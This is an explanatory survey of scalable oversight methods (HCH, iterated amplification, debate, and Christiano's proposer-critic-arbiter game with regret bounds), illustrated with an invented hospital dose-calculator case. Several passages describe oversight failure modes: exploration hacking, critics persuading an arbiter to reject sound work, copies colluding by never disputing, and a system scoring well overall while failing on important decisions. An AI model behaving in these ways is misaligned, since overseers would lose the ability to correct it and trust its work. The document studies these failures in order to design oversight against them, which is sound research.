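# Checking proposals with many copies of one overseer: critique, arbitration and limits

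## Why one overseer is multiplied, and what the copies do

Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check by themselves. One family of methods uses many copies of the overseer, the person who decides whether a piece of work is acceptable. These copies, or AI systems standing in for them, search the work for flaws, and disagreements about a flaw get more time and attention than the rest of the work. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, set out the first of these methods in blog posts between 2014 and 2016. Debate and iterated amplification, two training methods that he and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2018, extend this idea.

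### Work that one person cannot check

Part of the problem is the volume of work to review. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that code output per engineer there tripled within a year and that review became a bottleneck. After the company assigned a team of AI reviewers to nearly every proposed change, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. A person still approves the changes. These figures come from a product announcement, and a comment doesn't necessarily identify a fault. Still, about five in six changes had previously received no substantive comment, and some of them probably needed one.

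A flaw can also be very hard to find even when it is easy to recognise. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify all of it, but someone shown the few faulty lines could judge them quickly.

The same problem arises in an invented hospital case. The hospital uses a program that calculates drug doses from a patient's weight, and an AI coding system proposes a rewrite of some two thousand lines. The code that handles nearly every order is correct. One branch, which runs only when a clinician enters a dose in micrograms per kilogram, should convert micrograms to milligrams by dividing by 1,000, but it divides by 100. For a newborn of 3 kilograms and an order of 5 micrograms per kilogram, the right dose is 0.015 milligrams, but the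 program displays 0.15, ten times too much. The overseer is the hospital's chief pharmacist, who must accept or reject the change. She would understand the danger if she were shown the line, but she has only one afternoon, the branch runs a few times a month, and the usual test cases never reach it.

Recognition is not always so easy. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 human raters on eight sets of safety-related questions. In one condition, the raters saw up to three candidate answers from an AI model, in random order, each with a short rationale. When the model's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a candidate picked the right one on questions about deceptive behaviour, and 16% on questions about values. However, those raters were choosing between rival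 answers, and nobody pointed them to a faulty step. What an AI assistant displays also seems to matter a good deal. In the fact-checking experiments that Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI Complementarity*, people relied too much on an assistant that displayed its verdict, confidence and explanation, and trusted it more appropriately when it displayed only search results and evidence. A critic that shows the pharmacist the line of code and the arithmetic is closer to the assistant that displayed only evidence.

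### Checking a random sample

The obvious way to save an overseer's time is to check only some decisions. Christiano describes how this could work in *Human in counterfactual loop*. Each time the system wants to act, it has a very small random chance, say 0.001%, of consulting the human, who may take hours to answer. Whether or not it consults the human, the system predicts what the human would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. One person can then oversee many fast machines and think longer about each case. The system learns to predict from the occasional real consultations.

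Christiano argued that if the predictor is strong, any failure of the system comes from either a wrong prediction or a mistake the human would also have made. At the hospital, with a thousand proposed changes a year and a 0.001% chance that the coin sends each one to the pharmacist, she would see about one a century, so predictions would decide almost all of them. Even a perfect prediction only reproduces the verdict she would have reached, so if she would have missed the branch, the system would miss it too.

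Random sampling also ignores which decisions most need her attention. In *Handling errors with arguments*, Christiano replaced random selection with a second AI agent that decides which actions to challenge. Very roughly, the agent's chance of challenging an action is proportional to its chance of winning the dispute, so she spends more of her time on the decisions that look most suspect.

### The roles and the basic loop

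The cast of that post is small. Alice, an AI agent, proposes an action for a robot; Bob, another agent, may challenge it; Hugh, a human, decides who is right. In more general terms Alice is the proposer, Bob is a critic and Hugh is the arbiter. At the hospital the loop runs as follows:

1. The proposer puts forward the rewritten dose calculator.
2. One or more critics read it. Each either lets it pass or names a flaw, here the division by 100.
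3. If the proposer contests the objection, the two sides argue before the arbiter about that line and leave the other two thousand alone.
4. If no objection stands, the hospital installs the change. If one does, the proposal fails and the loop starts again with a new one.

Christiano attached payoffs to each outcome so that Alice gains by proposing well and Bob gains by challenging only what deserves it. Escalation means spending more time, copies or human attention on contested points than on uncontested ones, and this is the source of the savings. The pharmacist reads only one line carefully because nobody disputes the others.

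Hugh is both overseer and arbiter, but the two roles can be separated. In many recent experiments an AI model, called the judge, decides the disputes.

### Three meanings of "copy"

The purest sense of the word comes from a thought experiment in Christiano (2018), *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post first published in January 2016. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would answer it if he had the machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on. The name HCH is also recursive, since it stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". The pharmacist might ask one copy whether every branch of the calculator converts units correctly. That copy would hand each branch to another copy, and somewhere further down the tree a copy would have only a single division to check.

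The tree is useful only if the questions get smaller at each level. If every copy passes its question on unchanged, nobody ever answers it. Christiano conceded in the comments that when the chain of questions never ends, more than one machine fits the definition, and that ruling out a bad one takes further work. Size is another obstacle, since a tree ten levels deep in which each copy asks ten questions already holds about 1.1 billion copies. HCH is an ideal to approximate. Christiano called it his best way of specifying "a human's enlightened judgment" but added that it had plenty of problems.

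In the second sense, a copy is a model that has learned to judge as the person would. In one variant from Christiano's post, an algorithm predicts what the human would say after consulting that same algorithm. It only has to predict one person working with imperfect helpers, rather than HCH itself. Christiano expected this variant to give worse answers, but it is easier to build. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes such a model to save human time. The model would judge most debates in the human's place. It need not be as capable as the debaters, assuming that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Researchers can measure how closely its judgments match the human's by showing both the same debate.

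Most current experiments use "copy" in a third sense, for repeated runs of one AI model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a single Gemini model plays both proposer and critic on mathematics problems, with a different prompt for each role. A smaller Gemini model, which is not trained during the experiment, judges each exchange eight times. If six of the eight runs favour the proposer, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. None of these runs represents a particular person. Kenton and colleagues chose a weaker judge to imitate a situation they expect, in which developers use one generation of a model to oversee the training of the next.

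### Which assumptions carry over

Much of the reasoning about copies began with HCH, and only some of it survives the move to trained models.

Whoever the copies are, a judgment too large for one of them has to be split into pieces that one can handle. The copies also share blind spots. If the pharmacist does not know that a certain drug has an unusual unit, none of her duplicates know it, and a model that has learned from her verdicts is likely to repeat the gap. Errors also overlap between AI models. Shi and colleagues measured this overlap on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two sources fail on exactly the same items. Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini scored 0.60, while pairs of a human committee and a model scored 0.41. Two runs of the same model probably share more errors than these two models from different companies.

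Letting copies read each other's words creates a further risk. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a commentary on Christiano's approach, describes how a misleading argument that persuades one copy can spread to the others. Adding copies increases the number that might be persuaded.

The overseer's motives do not carry over to every system that stands in for her. A duplicate of the pharmacist wants a safe calculator because she does. A model that predicts her verdicts resembles her only as far as its predictions are accurate, and they may be wrong on new kinds of cases. An AI model acting as critic does what its training rewarded, which may have been winning disputes. Methods also differ in who answers a question. In iterated amplification, an independent copy answers each subquestion, whereas in debate, a debater with a position to defend gives the answer.

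The participants also no longer have equal ability. Every member of the HCH tree is exactly as clever as Hugh, but an AI critic may see far more than the arbiter does. The critic needs that advantage to find the faulty branch, but might also use it to persuade the arbiter to reject a sound one.

### Amplification and distillation

Amplification means combining many runs of an agent into a slower system that does better than a single run. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that cannot say in a single run whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks the agent how one measures solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The person can then answer that sugar is about six times more soluble. Christiano imagined an agent that takes one second and an amplified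 version that may take a day.

Developers recover the speed through distillation, which trains one fast model to give the answers that the slow system would have reached. Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares this scheme to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program. There, a neural network suggests moves, a long search that uses the network many times finds better ones, and the network then learns to predict the search's outcome without running it.

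Repeating the two steps can train successive generations of models. If H is the human and X is the current model, the next model is Distill(Amplify(H, X)). Suppose the current model can reliably tell micrograms from milligrams but can do little else. With several copies of it, the pharmacist can check a whole formula. The next model learns to check a formula in one go, and she can use copies of that model to check a whole branch.

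Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a working procedure. A human, H, receives a question, asks a model, X, a fixed number of subquestions, and uses the replies to write an answer. A second model, H′, learns to imitate H from records of these sessions. H′ and X then produce question-and-answer pairs in bulk without using any human time, and X trains on those pairs. X starts out answering at random, so at first it learns to answer only the questions that H can answer without help. As X improves, its replies help H give better answers.

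The procedure worked on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. X learned them almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. However, a hand-written program replaced H, so the experiment provides evidence about the training loop but not about whether people can split up real work. According to Cotra, the procedure also requires that neither amplification nor distillation introduce aims the human does not share, and that at least some people can keep improving their results by delegating to better and better assistants.

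### From blog posts to a company's safety plan

Christiano's *Approval directed agents* introduced the overseer in 2014. In it, an agent named Arthur takes whichever action his overseer, Hugh, would rate highest if he considered it at length. That December, Christiano added that Hugh could consult Arthur while rating Arthur's actions, which is the basic idea of amplification. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, recommended a $50,000 grant for his project on counterfactual oversight. According to the project summary that Kumar (2016) published in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, his motive was that direct human control over each decision becomes more limiting and more expensive as AI grows more capable.

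Irving and colleagues arrived at debate in 2018 by considering progressively harder tasks. People can demonstrate some tasks, and there are others they can't demonstrate but can judge once they see the result. For harder tasks, they need a system that points out flaws. Since a claimed flaw may be mistaken, someone must be able to challenge the criticism, and then the reply to it. This sequence leads naturally to two AI systems arguing before a human. The value of debate depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues called empirical, which is that lying in such a contest is harder than refuting a lie.

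By 2025 the idea was an established part of Google DeepMind's plans. Shah and colleagues call it amplified oversight and make it the first step in their defence against misalignment, which they define as an AI system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend. They want human feedback on an AI output to be as good as if the human understood all of the system's reasons for producing it and could reflect without limit. Their standard example is two copies of a model pointing out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. Developers would train the model on the judge's verdicts, with monitoring and restricted access as a second line of defence in case the training fails. Shah and colleagues expect people to delegate parts of the judging as their trust in the AI grows, and they leave open what form the human's part should take.

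## Rewarding the proposer and the challenger

An AI critic rewarded for every objection will object to everything, while one penalized for mistaken objections but not rewarded for correct ones will stay silent. In *Handling errors with arguments*, Christiano proposed payoffs meant to avoid both problems and offered a proof that, under certain assumptions, they keep a robot's actions close to the best available.

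### The game

The robot carries out Alice's proposal unless Bob challenges it. If he does, the two argue before Hugh, who decides whether the action is roughly optimal. Christiano did not specify the procedure for this argument.

| What happens | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bob does not challenge | 1 | 0 |
| Bob challenges and Alice convinces Hugh | 1 | −1 |
| Bob challenges and convinces Hugh | −1 | 1 |

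Suppose they play three rounds at the hospital, with the AI coding system as Alice and the chief pharmacist as Hugh.

In the first round, Alice proposes a sound change to the code for orders in milligrams. Bob finds nothing wrong and says nothing. Alice gets 1 and Bob gets 0.

In the second, Alice proposes the rewrite that divides micrograms by 100. Bob challenges it and works through the newborn's dose, which comes out ten times too high. The pharmacist agrees with him, so Alice gets −1 and Bob gets 1.

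In the third round, Alice proposes the corrected version, and Bob challenges it, claiming that the new figure is ten times too small. Alice repeats Bob's arithmetic from the previous round and wins. She gets 1 and he gets −1.

Bob therefore gains by challenging only when he is more likely than not to win. If his chance of winning is p, a challenge earns him 2p − 1 points on average, and silence earns him 0. Alice scores the same whether Bob stays silent or challenges and loses, but a frivolous challenge still takes up some of the pharmacist's time.

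### Why occasional mistakes are a problem

In *Handling adversarial errors* (2016), Christiano explained why he didn't want to rely on training Alice until she stops making mistakes. Even thorough training will miss some features of the world, just as the hospital's usual test cases never include an order in micrograms per kilogram. Theorists can often prove that a learner will make few mistakes in total, but they can say little about when. Christiano wanted a design that would survive a small number of mistakes even if they came at the worst possible moments.

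A small number of mistakes can also mean many bad decisions, because a learner corrects itself only when a bad decision gets negative feedback. If people check a random 1% of decisions, the learner will make about 99 bad decisions that nobody checks before one gets negative feedback.

Christiano illustrated this with a question about prime numbers. Someone asks an AI system whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, they ask the same question about each half of the range and see whether the three answers are consistent. They then pick a half at random and repeat the process until they reach a single number, which they check by hand. Suppose the system's only false belief is that 1 is prime. Its answer about the full range is then wrong, but all its answers are consistent, and the hand check exposes the error only if the descent ends at 1, which happens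 one time in 8,000. Christiano concluded that the learner's attention has to go to the points most likely to be surprising, and he gave Bob the job of directing it there in his next post.

### Regret

Regret is how much less a learner scores in total than the strategy it is compared with. In the three rounds at the hospital, Alice scored 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. She would have scored 3 by proposing sound code every time and defending it, so her regret is 2. Bob scored 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. He would have scored 1 by challenging only the faulty rewrite, so his regret is 1.

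Learning theorists prove upper limits on this number. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) restates a standard one for a learner that chooses among m strategies in each of T rounds, earns between 0 and 1 point a round, and then sees how every strategy would have done. At least one method keeps its regret below √(2T log m), even if an adversary picks the rounds. With ten strategies, the limit is about 68 points over 1,000 rounds and about 679 over 100,000. The limit on average regret per round falls to a tenth, but the limit on total regret keeps growing, and Christiano's argument depends on the total.

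### The assumptions and the proof

Leaving aside malicious statements, for which Christiano added further AI agents as watchdogs, the proof needs four assumptions:

- In every round there is a near-optimal action that someone can defend in argument, and Alice does nearly as well as a strategy that always finds and defends one.
- For every clearly worse action there is an argument that would convince Hugh, and Bob does nearly as well as a strategy that always finds it.
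- "Nearly as well" means at most R points less over all the rounds, so R is an upper limit on each player's regret.
- After a dispute, the two payoffs add up to zero.

Alice is compared with a strategy that never loses a dispute and so earns one point in every round. Each dispute she loses puts her two points further behind that strategy, because she scores −1 instead of 1. She can't fall more than R points behind, so she loses at most R/2 disputes.

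Now let B be the number of bad proposals Alice makes. Bob is compared with a strategy that challenges exactly those proposals and wins every time, so that strategy scores B. Bob scores the disputes he wins minus the disputes he loses. His regret is therefore B − wins + losses, which is at most R. Each of his wins is a defeat for Alice, and she has at most R/2 defeats, so B + losses is at most 3R/2.

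So Alice makes at most 3R/2 bad proposals, and Hugh hears at most R/2 + 3R/2 = 2R disputes. Christiano used R = 20 as his example, which would mean at most 30 bad proposals and 40 disputes, however many decisions the robot makes, provided R doesn't grow.

Christiano's proof takes a slightly different route and contains a slip. In one step, he claims that Alice's and Bob's payoffs add up to zero in almost every round. This is true only of disputed rounds. In an undisputed round the payoffs are 1 and 0, which add up to 1, and if the theorem is right, nearly all rounds are undisputed. The count above assumes a total of zero only in disputed rounds, and it reaches the same conclusion as his proof.

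Even thirty bad proposals may be too many if one of them is the faulty dose calculator and Bob misses it. Christiano therefore gave Bob R chances, one after another, to challenge each proposal. He argued that with this change the robot takes a near-optimal action in every round.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Some good actions may be hard to defend. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, point out that an agent may know certain truths only from having seen many examples, with no chain of reasoning to offer. If the best action is of this kind, Alice gets a higher reward by proposing a worse one that she can argue for. Christiano allowed for a middle ground between good plans, which Alice can defend, and bad plans, which Bob can attack. The guarantee is then only that a bad plan won't get through as long as a good one is available.

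Alice also has to stick with her proposal when an objection is false, and developers can train for that. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), a model solves a problem and then receives a criticism, which comes from a helpful critic that points out the error if the solution is wrong, or from a misleading critic that invents one if it is right. The model isn't told which critic it faces, and it wins by keeping a correct answer or fixing a wrong one.

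Christiano thought that if good actions can be defended, bad ones can be exposed, at least when Bob is as capable as Alice. Bob can propose a better action and argue that it is better. This seems right when the overseer can compare the two actions. But a second rewrite of two thousand lines would not help the pharmacist much, because she needs to see the faulty line in the first.

She may also be wrong about the line. Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to average out over training, but worry about systematic ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which. Even a 1% error rate could do a lot of damage in Christiano's game, because Alice chooses what to propose. If some kind of bad proposal always gets past the pharmacist, Alice loses nothing by making it, while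 Bob loses a point whenever he objects, so if he learns well he will stop objecting.

The assumption that both players learn well is probably the most demanding. When Bob stays silent, he gets 0 and never finds out whether he would have won. In his foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi describes a similar case in which a spam filter gets user feedback only on the emails that reach the inbox. Missing feedback can make learning much slower. According to *Online guarantees and AI control*, another of Christiano's posts, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies when a learner can see how each of them would have done. When the learner has to try a strategy to evaluate it, regret typically grows in proportion to the number of strategies. For 1,000 strategies, the two figures are about 7 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

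A limit on total regret also allows strange behaviour. Christiano imagined a system that predicts as well as any human overall and is far better than humans at predicting some trivial detail. Each time it gets the detail right, it gains a point on the humans it is compared with. It can then make completely wrong predictions whenever a decision is important, because the points it has gained offset these errors in the total. He suggested comparing the system with improved versions of itself, such as a team of the system and a person who takes over the important decisions, but called this "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least".

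The worry came up again in an exchange with Christiano, *"Max out the regret during training" is extremely infeasible*. The other participant objected that if a model finishes training with regret 1,000 points below the proven limit, it could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without exceeding that limit. Christiano agreed, and replied that you would have to run the model 1,001 times to be sure of one good answer, which would still probably take little compute compared with training it. He also accepted that the model might incur the remaining regret after deployment, and that people would then have to supply more feedback.

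Buhl and colleagues also warn of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. They know of no reliable way to rule it out. One of their ideas is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the earlier training had already brought out Bob's strong attacks.

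The zero-sum assumption covers only disputed rounds, and Christiano called it very mild because Hugh means to declare one winner and one loser in each. The pair gets one point in total from an undisputed round and zero from a disputed one, so two copies of a model that cared about their joint score would never disagree in front of Hugh. The proof excludes this by assuming that Bob cares only about his own score.

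### When regret grows with the number of rounds

In general, regret must grow roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Christiano's example is a learner choosing between two options with random payoffs. After T rounds, it can estimate each average payoff only to within about 1/√T, so it loses about that much per round, or about √T in total.

This makes the version in which Bob gets R chances at each proposal unworkable. If the robot makes N decisions, there are T = R × N rounds. Setting R = √T gives R = √(R × N), so R = N. For 1,000 decisions, Bob would need 1,000 chances at each, which makes a million rounds, whose square root is 1,000. The theorem would then allow about as many disputes as there are decisions, so Hugh could have as much work as if he made every decision himself.

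Christiano replied that this game is easier than the general case. For some problems, regret depends on how much the best strategy loses rather than on the number of rounds, and in his game the best strategy should lose very little. Alice also only has to avoid clearly bad actions, not find the exact optimum. He admitted that he hadn't worked out the details and that this could be a key challenge, since everything depends on beating √T.

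A later proof supports part of this reply. In *Make the Minority Great Again*, Allen-Zhu, Bubeck and Li (2018) studied a learner that receives advice from a set of strategies, picks one option and sees only that option's result. The learner's regret is its extra loss compared with the best strategy. They proved that it can be limited to an amount that grows with the square root of the best strategy's total loss, plus a term that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. With two options, 1,000 strategies and a million rounds, and ignoring constant factors, the older limit on regret is about 3,700 points, while the new one is about 41 if the best strategy loses nothing.

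This result applies well to Alice, because the strategy she is compared with never loses a dispute. It applies less well to Bob, because his best strategy scores 0 whenever it rightly stays silent, which is halfway between his worst and best payoffs. The theorem measures loss from the best payoff, so every undisputed round counts as a loss for him. For the theorem to be useful in Bob's case, his payoffs would have to be restated without using information he lacks when he stays silent.

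The 2018 method is also slow when there are many strategies, as *First- and Second-Order Bounds for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) notes. *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives a faster method, which needs little computation beyond that of an ordinary prediction method. Its proven limits apply to fairly simple families of models, but Alice and Bob would be neural networks. Christiano conceded in *Low stakes alignment* (2021) that one usually can't prove much of interest about neural networks, though he expected them to behave as if a similar limit held.

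That post also describes a situation in which √T is good enough. Suppose no single decision can cause a loss greater than a small amount ρ, and developers retrain the model after at most k further decisions. The total loss then grows like ρk√T, which is a shrinking fraction of the possible loss as T grows. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and a million decisions, it would be about 10,000 out of a possible million. The layout of the pharmacist's screen might be low-stakes in this sense, unlike a newborn's dose. Christiano warned that many small decisions can still add up to a disaster if people can't understand any of them.

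Buhl and colleagues build their argument on this low-stakes case. Their AI agent does research inside an offline data centre, which its developers reset after each run of perhaps twelve hours. Every action is open to debate, and the developers keep retraining the agent on the results. The aim is to keep the share of wrong answers below some limit and to show separately that so few errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make this argument strongly.

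Theoretical work on decisions that can't be undone also includes agents that ask for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on a proof that an agent can avoid catastrophe by asking a human mentor a limited number of questions, provided it can apply what it learns to similar situations. This agent must recognize unfamiliar situations itself, whereas in Christiano's game a second agent does so.

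### When there is little left to find

If the game works, Alice's proposals are almost all sound and Bob earns almost nothing. On sound proposals, a careful critic and one that never looks both score 0, so training no longer favors the careful one. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that Bob inspects every proposal and that inspection takes no effort.

Suppose instead that Bob loses 0.02 points for each inspection and always finds a flaw if there is one. He then gains from inspecting only if more than 2% of proposals are flawed. Suppose also that writing sound code takes Alice extra effort equivalent to losing 0.1 points. If Bob inspects a share a of her proposals, a flawed one earns her 1 − 2a on average and a sound one earns her 0.9, so she has reason to be careful only if he inspects more than 5%. They settle at the point where 2% of proposals are flawed and Bob inspects 5% of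 all proposals, because neither gains by changing. With a thousand changes a year, the hospital would install about 19 flawed ones that nobody had inspected.

Blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. An optimistic rollup processes transactions away from the main blockchain and accepts the results unless someone challenges them within a set period. The party that posts a result puts down a deposit, and a successful challenger receives some or all of it. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) works out how often the parties cheat and check when both act purely for gain. The share of false claims settles at the cost of checking divided by the sum of the reward for catching a false claim and the checker's loss from missing one.

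A bigger reward doesn't lead to more checking. Mamageishvili and Felten give an example in which checking costs 1 dollar, the deposit is 1 million, a checker who misses a false claim loses 100,000, and a successful theft could take 1 billion. Under their formulas, about one claim in 1.1 million is false, and the checker checks 99.9% of the time. If the deposit rises to 10 million, false claims fall to about one in 10 million, but checking falls to 99.0% because there are fewer false claims to catch. The chance that a claim is false and goes unchecked stays at roughly one in a billion.

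Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, adds the possibility that a challenger objects without checking. In Christiano's game, doing so is worthwhile only if more than half of all proposals are bad, so with a good proposer the bigger danger is that the challenger stays silent. One of several remedies Landis considers is to plant mistakes on purpose. Mamageishvili and Felten found that a checker would always check if false claims came often enough, but that no proposer would choose to lose that many deposits, so the system's designer would have to plant the false claims and pay for them. At the hospital, planting a known flaw in 3% of proposals would more than cover Bob's cost of 0.02, as long as he couldn't tell which proposals were tests and someone removed the flaws before installation. Landis worries that checkers could identify likely tests, because if only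 certain participants plant mistakes, checkers may look only at their work.

Another possibility is to pay for the checking itself. Landis suggests hiding rewards that a checker can find only by searching properly. Mamageishvili and Felten would have checkers post their results at random times, and a checker can recognise those times only by doing the whole computation. *Looking for Attention* (2025) analyses random attention tests with a penalty for anyone who fails to respond. These tests show whether a checker is present, but not whether it is thinking hard.

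One experiment suggests that planted errors can help a critic learn. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small language model against each other on mathematics problems. One copy turned a correct step of a solution into a subtly wrong one, and the other judged whether the step was correct. The winner got a reward of 1 and the loser −1. To make sure that a planted error was real, the researchers had a model finish each solution several times from both the original step and the altered one. They kept the altered step only if the model succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version. They also mixed in correct steps so that the critic couldn't win by objecting to everything. The critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a test with human-labelled solutions, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. Chen and colleagues noticed that the critic improved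 more when the two sides were evenly matched, so in a second round of training they set the newer error-planter against the older critic. A critic that wins nearly every time probably has little left to learn from, as does one whose proposer never errs.

Having several challengers can weaken the incentive further. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) shows that if only one challenger can collect the reward, it must exceed the combined checking costs of everyone competing for it. If sixty critics each spent 0.02 points checking the faulty dose calculator for an equal chance at one point, each would lose points on average, even though the flaw is certainly there. The incentive is weaker still if the proposer can decide whose challenge comes first, because an accomplice can then take the reward every time. Splitting the reward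 among all successful challengers removes the advantage of being first, but the total must still cover all their costs.

### Challenges and random checks

An overseer can catch many more flaws by reviewing doubtful cases instead of a random sample. Suppose five of the hospital's thousand yearly changes are flawed and the pharmacist has time to review twenty. If she picks them at random, she will catch one flawed change every ten years on average. If Bob picks them and is right only one time in five, she will catch four a year. But Bob would then lose four of every five disputes, and under his current payoffs he would do better to keep quiet. To make it worth his while to speak up, the hospital would have to reward him more for a success or penalize him less for a failure.

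Christiano compared this to active learning, in which a machine learning system chooses which examples people label. Each of Hugh's verdicts is also training data, and the players usually learn more from a verdict on a disputed case than from one on a case that nobody doubted.

Random checks can also deter bad proposals if the penalties are large enough. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes a punishment that grows as detection becomes less likely. If a forbidden action gains the agent one point and people detect it 1% of the time, the penalty has to be more than 99 points. Landis's model of random checks leads to the same inequality, but the deposit limits the penalty, so the checking rate has to rise instead. If cheating gains 24 times the deposit, someone has to check more than 96% of the results, which is almost as much work as checking them all.

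Large penalties also have side effects. Saunders gives the example of an AI that writes critical essays and faces a heavy penalty for plagiarism. To avoid repeating an existing book by accident, it might write about an obscure blog post rather than Shakespeare. It would also prefer actions whose faults, if any, would be harder to detect. Christiano's largest penalty is two points, the difference between 1 and −1, so his proposer has less incentive to be overcautious.

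Adding a challenger slows the system because Bob has to look at every action. Christiano estimated that if Bob thinks for about as long as Alice and gets R chances, the whole system takes about R times as long as Alice alone, which he thought was probably unacceptable even for small R. He suggested that Bob could first check only whether an action might do irreversible damage and then examine its quality in a small random share of cases. Bob could also ask Alice to justify her decision to him before he took it to Hugh.

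A small random sample is still worth keeping alongside the challenger, because the pharmacist can't learn from Bob's disputes how many flaws he misses. If she reviewed 200 randomly chosen changes that he had let pass and found two bad ones, she would know that roughly 1% of what he passes is flawed.

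## Choosing how many critics to use and how different they should be

Christiano gave Bob R chances to challenge each proposal, which in effect gave Alice R critics instead of one. More critics find more flaws, but they raise more false alarms and use more computing time. How much each critic adds depends largely on whether it misses the same flaws as the others.

### Repeated chances to challenge

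Suppose R, the limit on Bob's total regret, is 20. If he gets 20 chances to challenge the faulty dose calculator and takes none of them, he forgoes 20 points on that one proposal and reaches the limit. In practice he could have stopped the proposal only once, but he treats each chance as a separate game, and his regret is added up across those games. He still loses a point for each failed challenge, so he can't make many more than 20 of them.

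Christiano conceded that this may look like a trick. He explained why it works by picturing Bob as a large collection of agents, one of which is drawn at random to act each time. A regret limit of 20 then means roughly that at least 5% of the agents behave sensibly. The rest may have misunderstood the task or may be waiting for a chance to do damage. If 5% are sensible, 20 draws include at least one sensible agent with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and it takes 59 draws to reach 95%.

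A 64% chance of catching the bad proposal is well short of the certainty in Christiano's argument, because the limit here applies to Bob's average losses rather than his actual losses. Bob forgoes an average of 0.95 points at each chance, or 19 points over the 20 chances at one bad proposal. That is within the limit, yet he misses the proposal altogether 36% of the time. To rule out every miss, the limit has to apply to his actual losses, and he needs at least one more chance than the number of points in the limit.

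The main difficulty is the time that so many chances take. Christiano would have liked critics to add only 10% or 1% to the running time. With R at 1,000, an overhead of 1% would give Bob one hundred-thousandth of Alice's thinking time for each chance. Christiano's suggestion that Bob first rule out irreversible harm would help, because that may take much less time than certifying that a plan is good.

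He had other ideas for saving time. If Alice can do irreversible damage only through a long series of steps, Bob can check just a few of them, as long as he can interrupt the series. With 50 harmful steps and a one-in-ten chance of checking each, he would miss all of them about 0.5% of the time, assuming he recognises any harmful step he checks. Alice and Bob could also arrange their surroundings so that harm is easier to rule out. For example, the hospital might add a small separate program that refuses any dose above a fixed maximum per kilogram. Bob's runs could also share some of their work, but this makes them less independent. If all twenty read the same summary of the two thousand lines and the summary omits the microgram branch, none of them will find the error.

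### What extra critics add

If N critics search independently and each finds a given flaw with probability p, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The same formula gives the chance that at least one critic wrongly objects to a sound proposal, if p is instead the probability that each critic does so.

Suppose that 20 of the hospital's thousand yearly changes are flawed, and that each critic finds 30% of the flaws and wrongly objects to 5% of the sound changes. One critic catches 6 flaws and objects to 49 sound changes. Five independent critics together catch about 17 flaws and object to about 222 sound changes.

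Now suppose the critics are copies of one model. Every copy misses the same half of the 20 flaws and has a 60% chance of finding each of the others. One copy still catches 6 flaws on average, so testing a single critic would not reveal the shared blind spots. But five copies together catch only about 10, and adding more copies cannot raise the total above 10.

| Critics | Flaws caught if critics are independent | Flaws caught if half are invisible to all | Sound changes that draw an objection |
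|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 49 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 8.4 | 96 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 9.9 | 222 |
| 10 | 19.4 | 10.0 | 393 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 629 |

The last column is accurate only if critics raise false alarms independently. Copies would probably repeat some of each other's false alarms, so the real total would be lower.

At ten minutes each, 222 false alarms would take the pharmacist 37 hours to check. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do. The fifth independent critic finds 1.4 more flaws and raises 40 more false alarms, or about 28 false alarms for each additional flaw. If half of the flaws are invisible to all copies, the fifth critic finds only 0.15 more flaws, with about 260 false alarms for each. Checking that many could be justified to catch a tenfold overdose in a newborn, but not to catch a badly placed button on the screen.

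The hospital could find out which situation it is in by planting flaws and comparing which ones two critics find. If the critics are independent, both will find about 18% of the flaws that at least one finds. If half the flaws are invisible to both, the figure will be about 43%. A high overlap means that a third critic of the same type will add less than the formula predicts, but it doesn't prove that there are shared blind spots, because some flaws may be easier for everyone to find.

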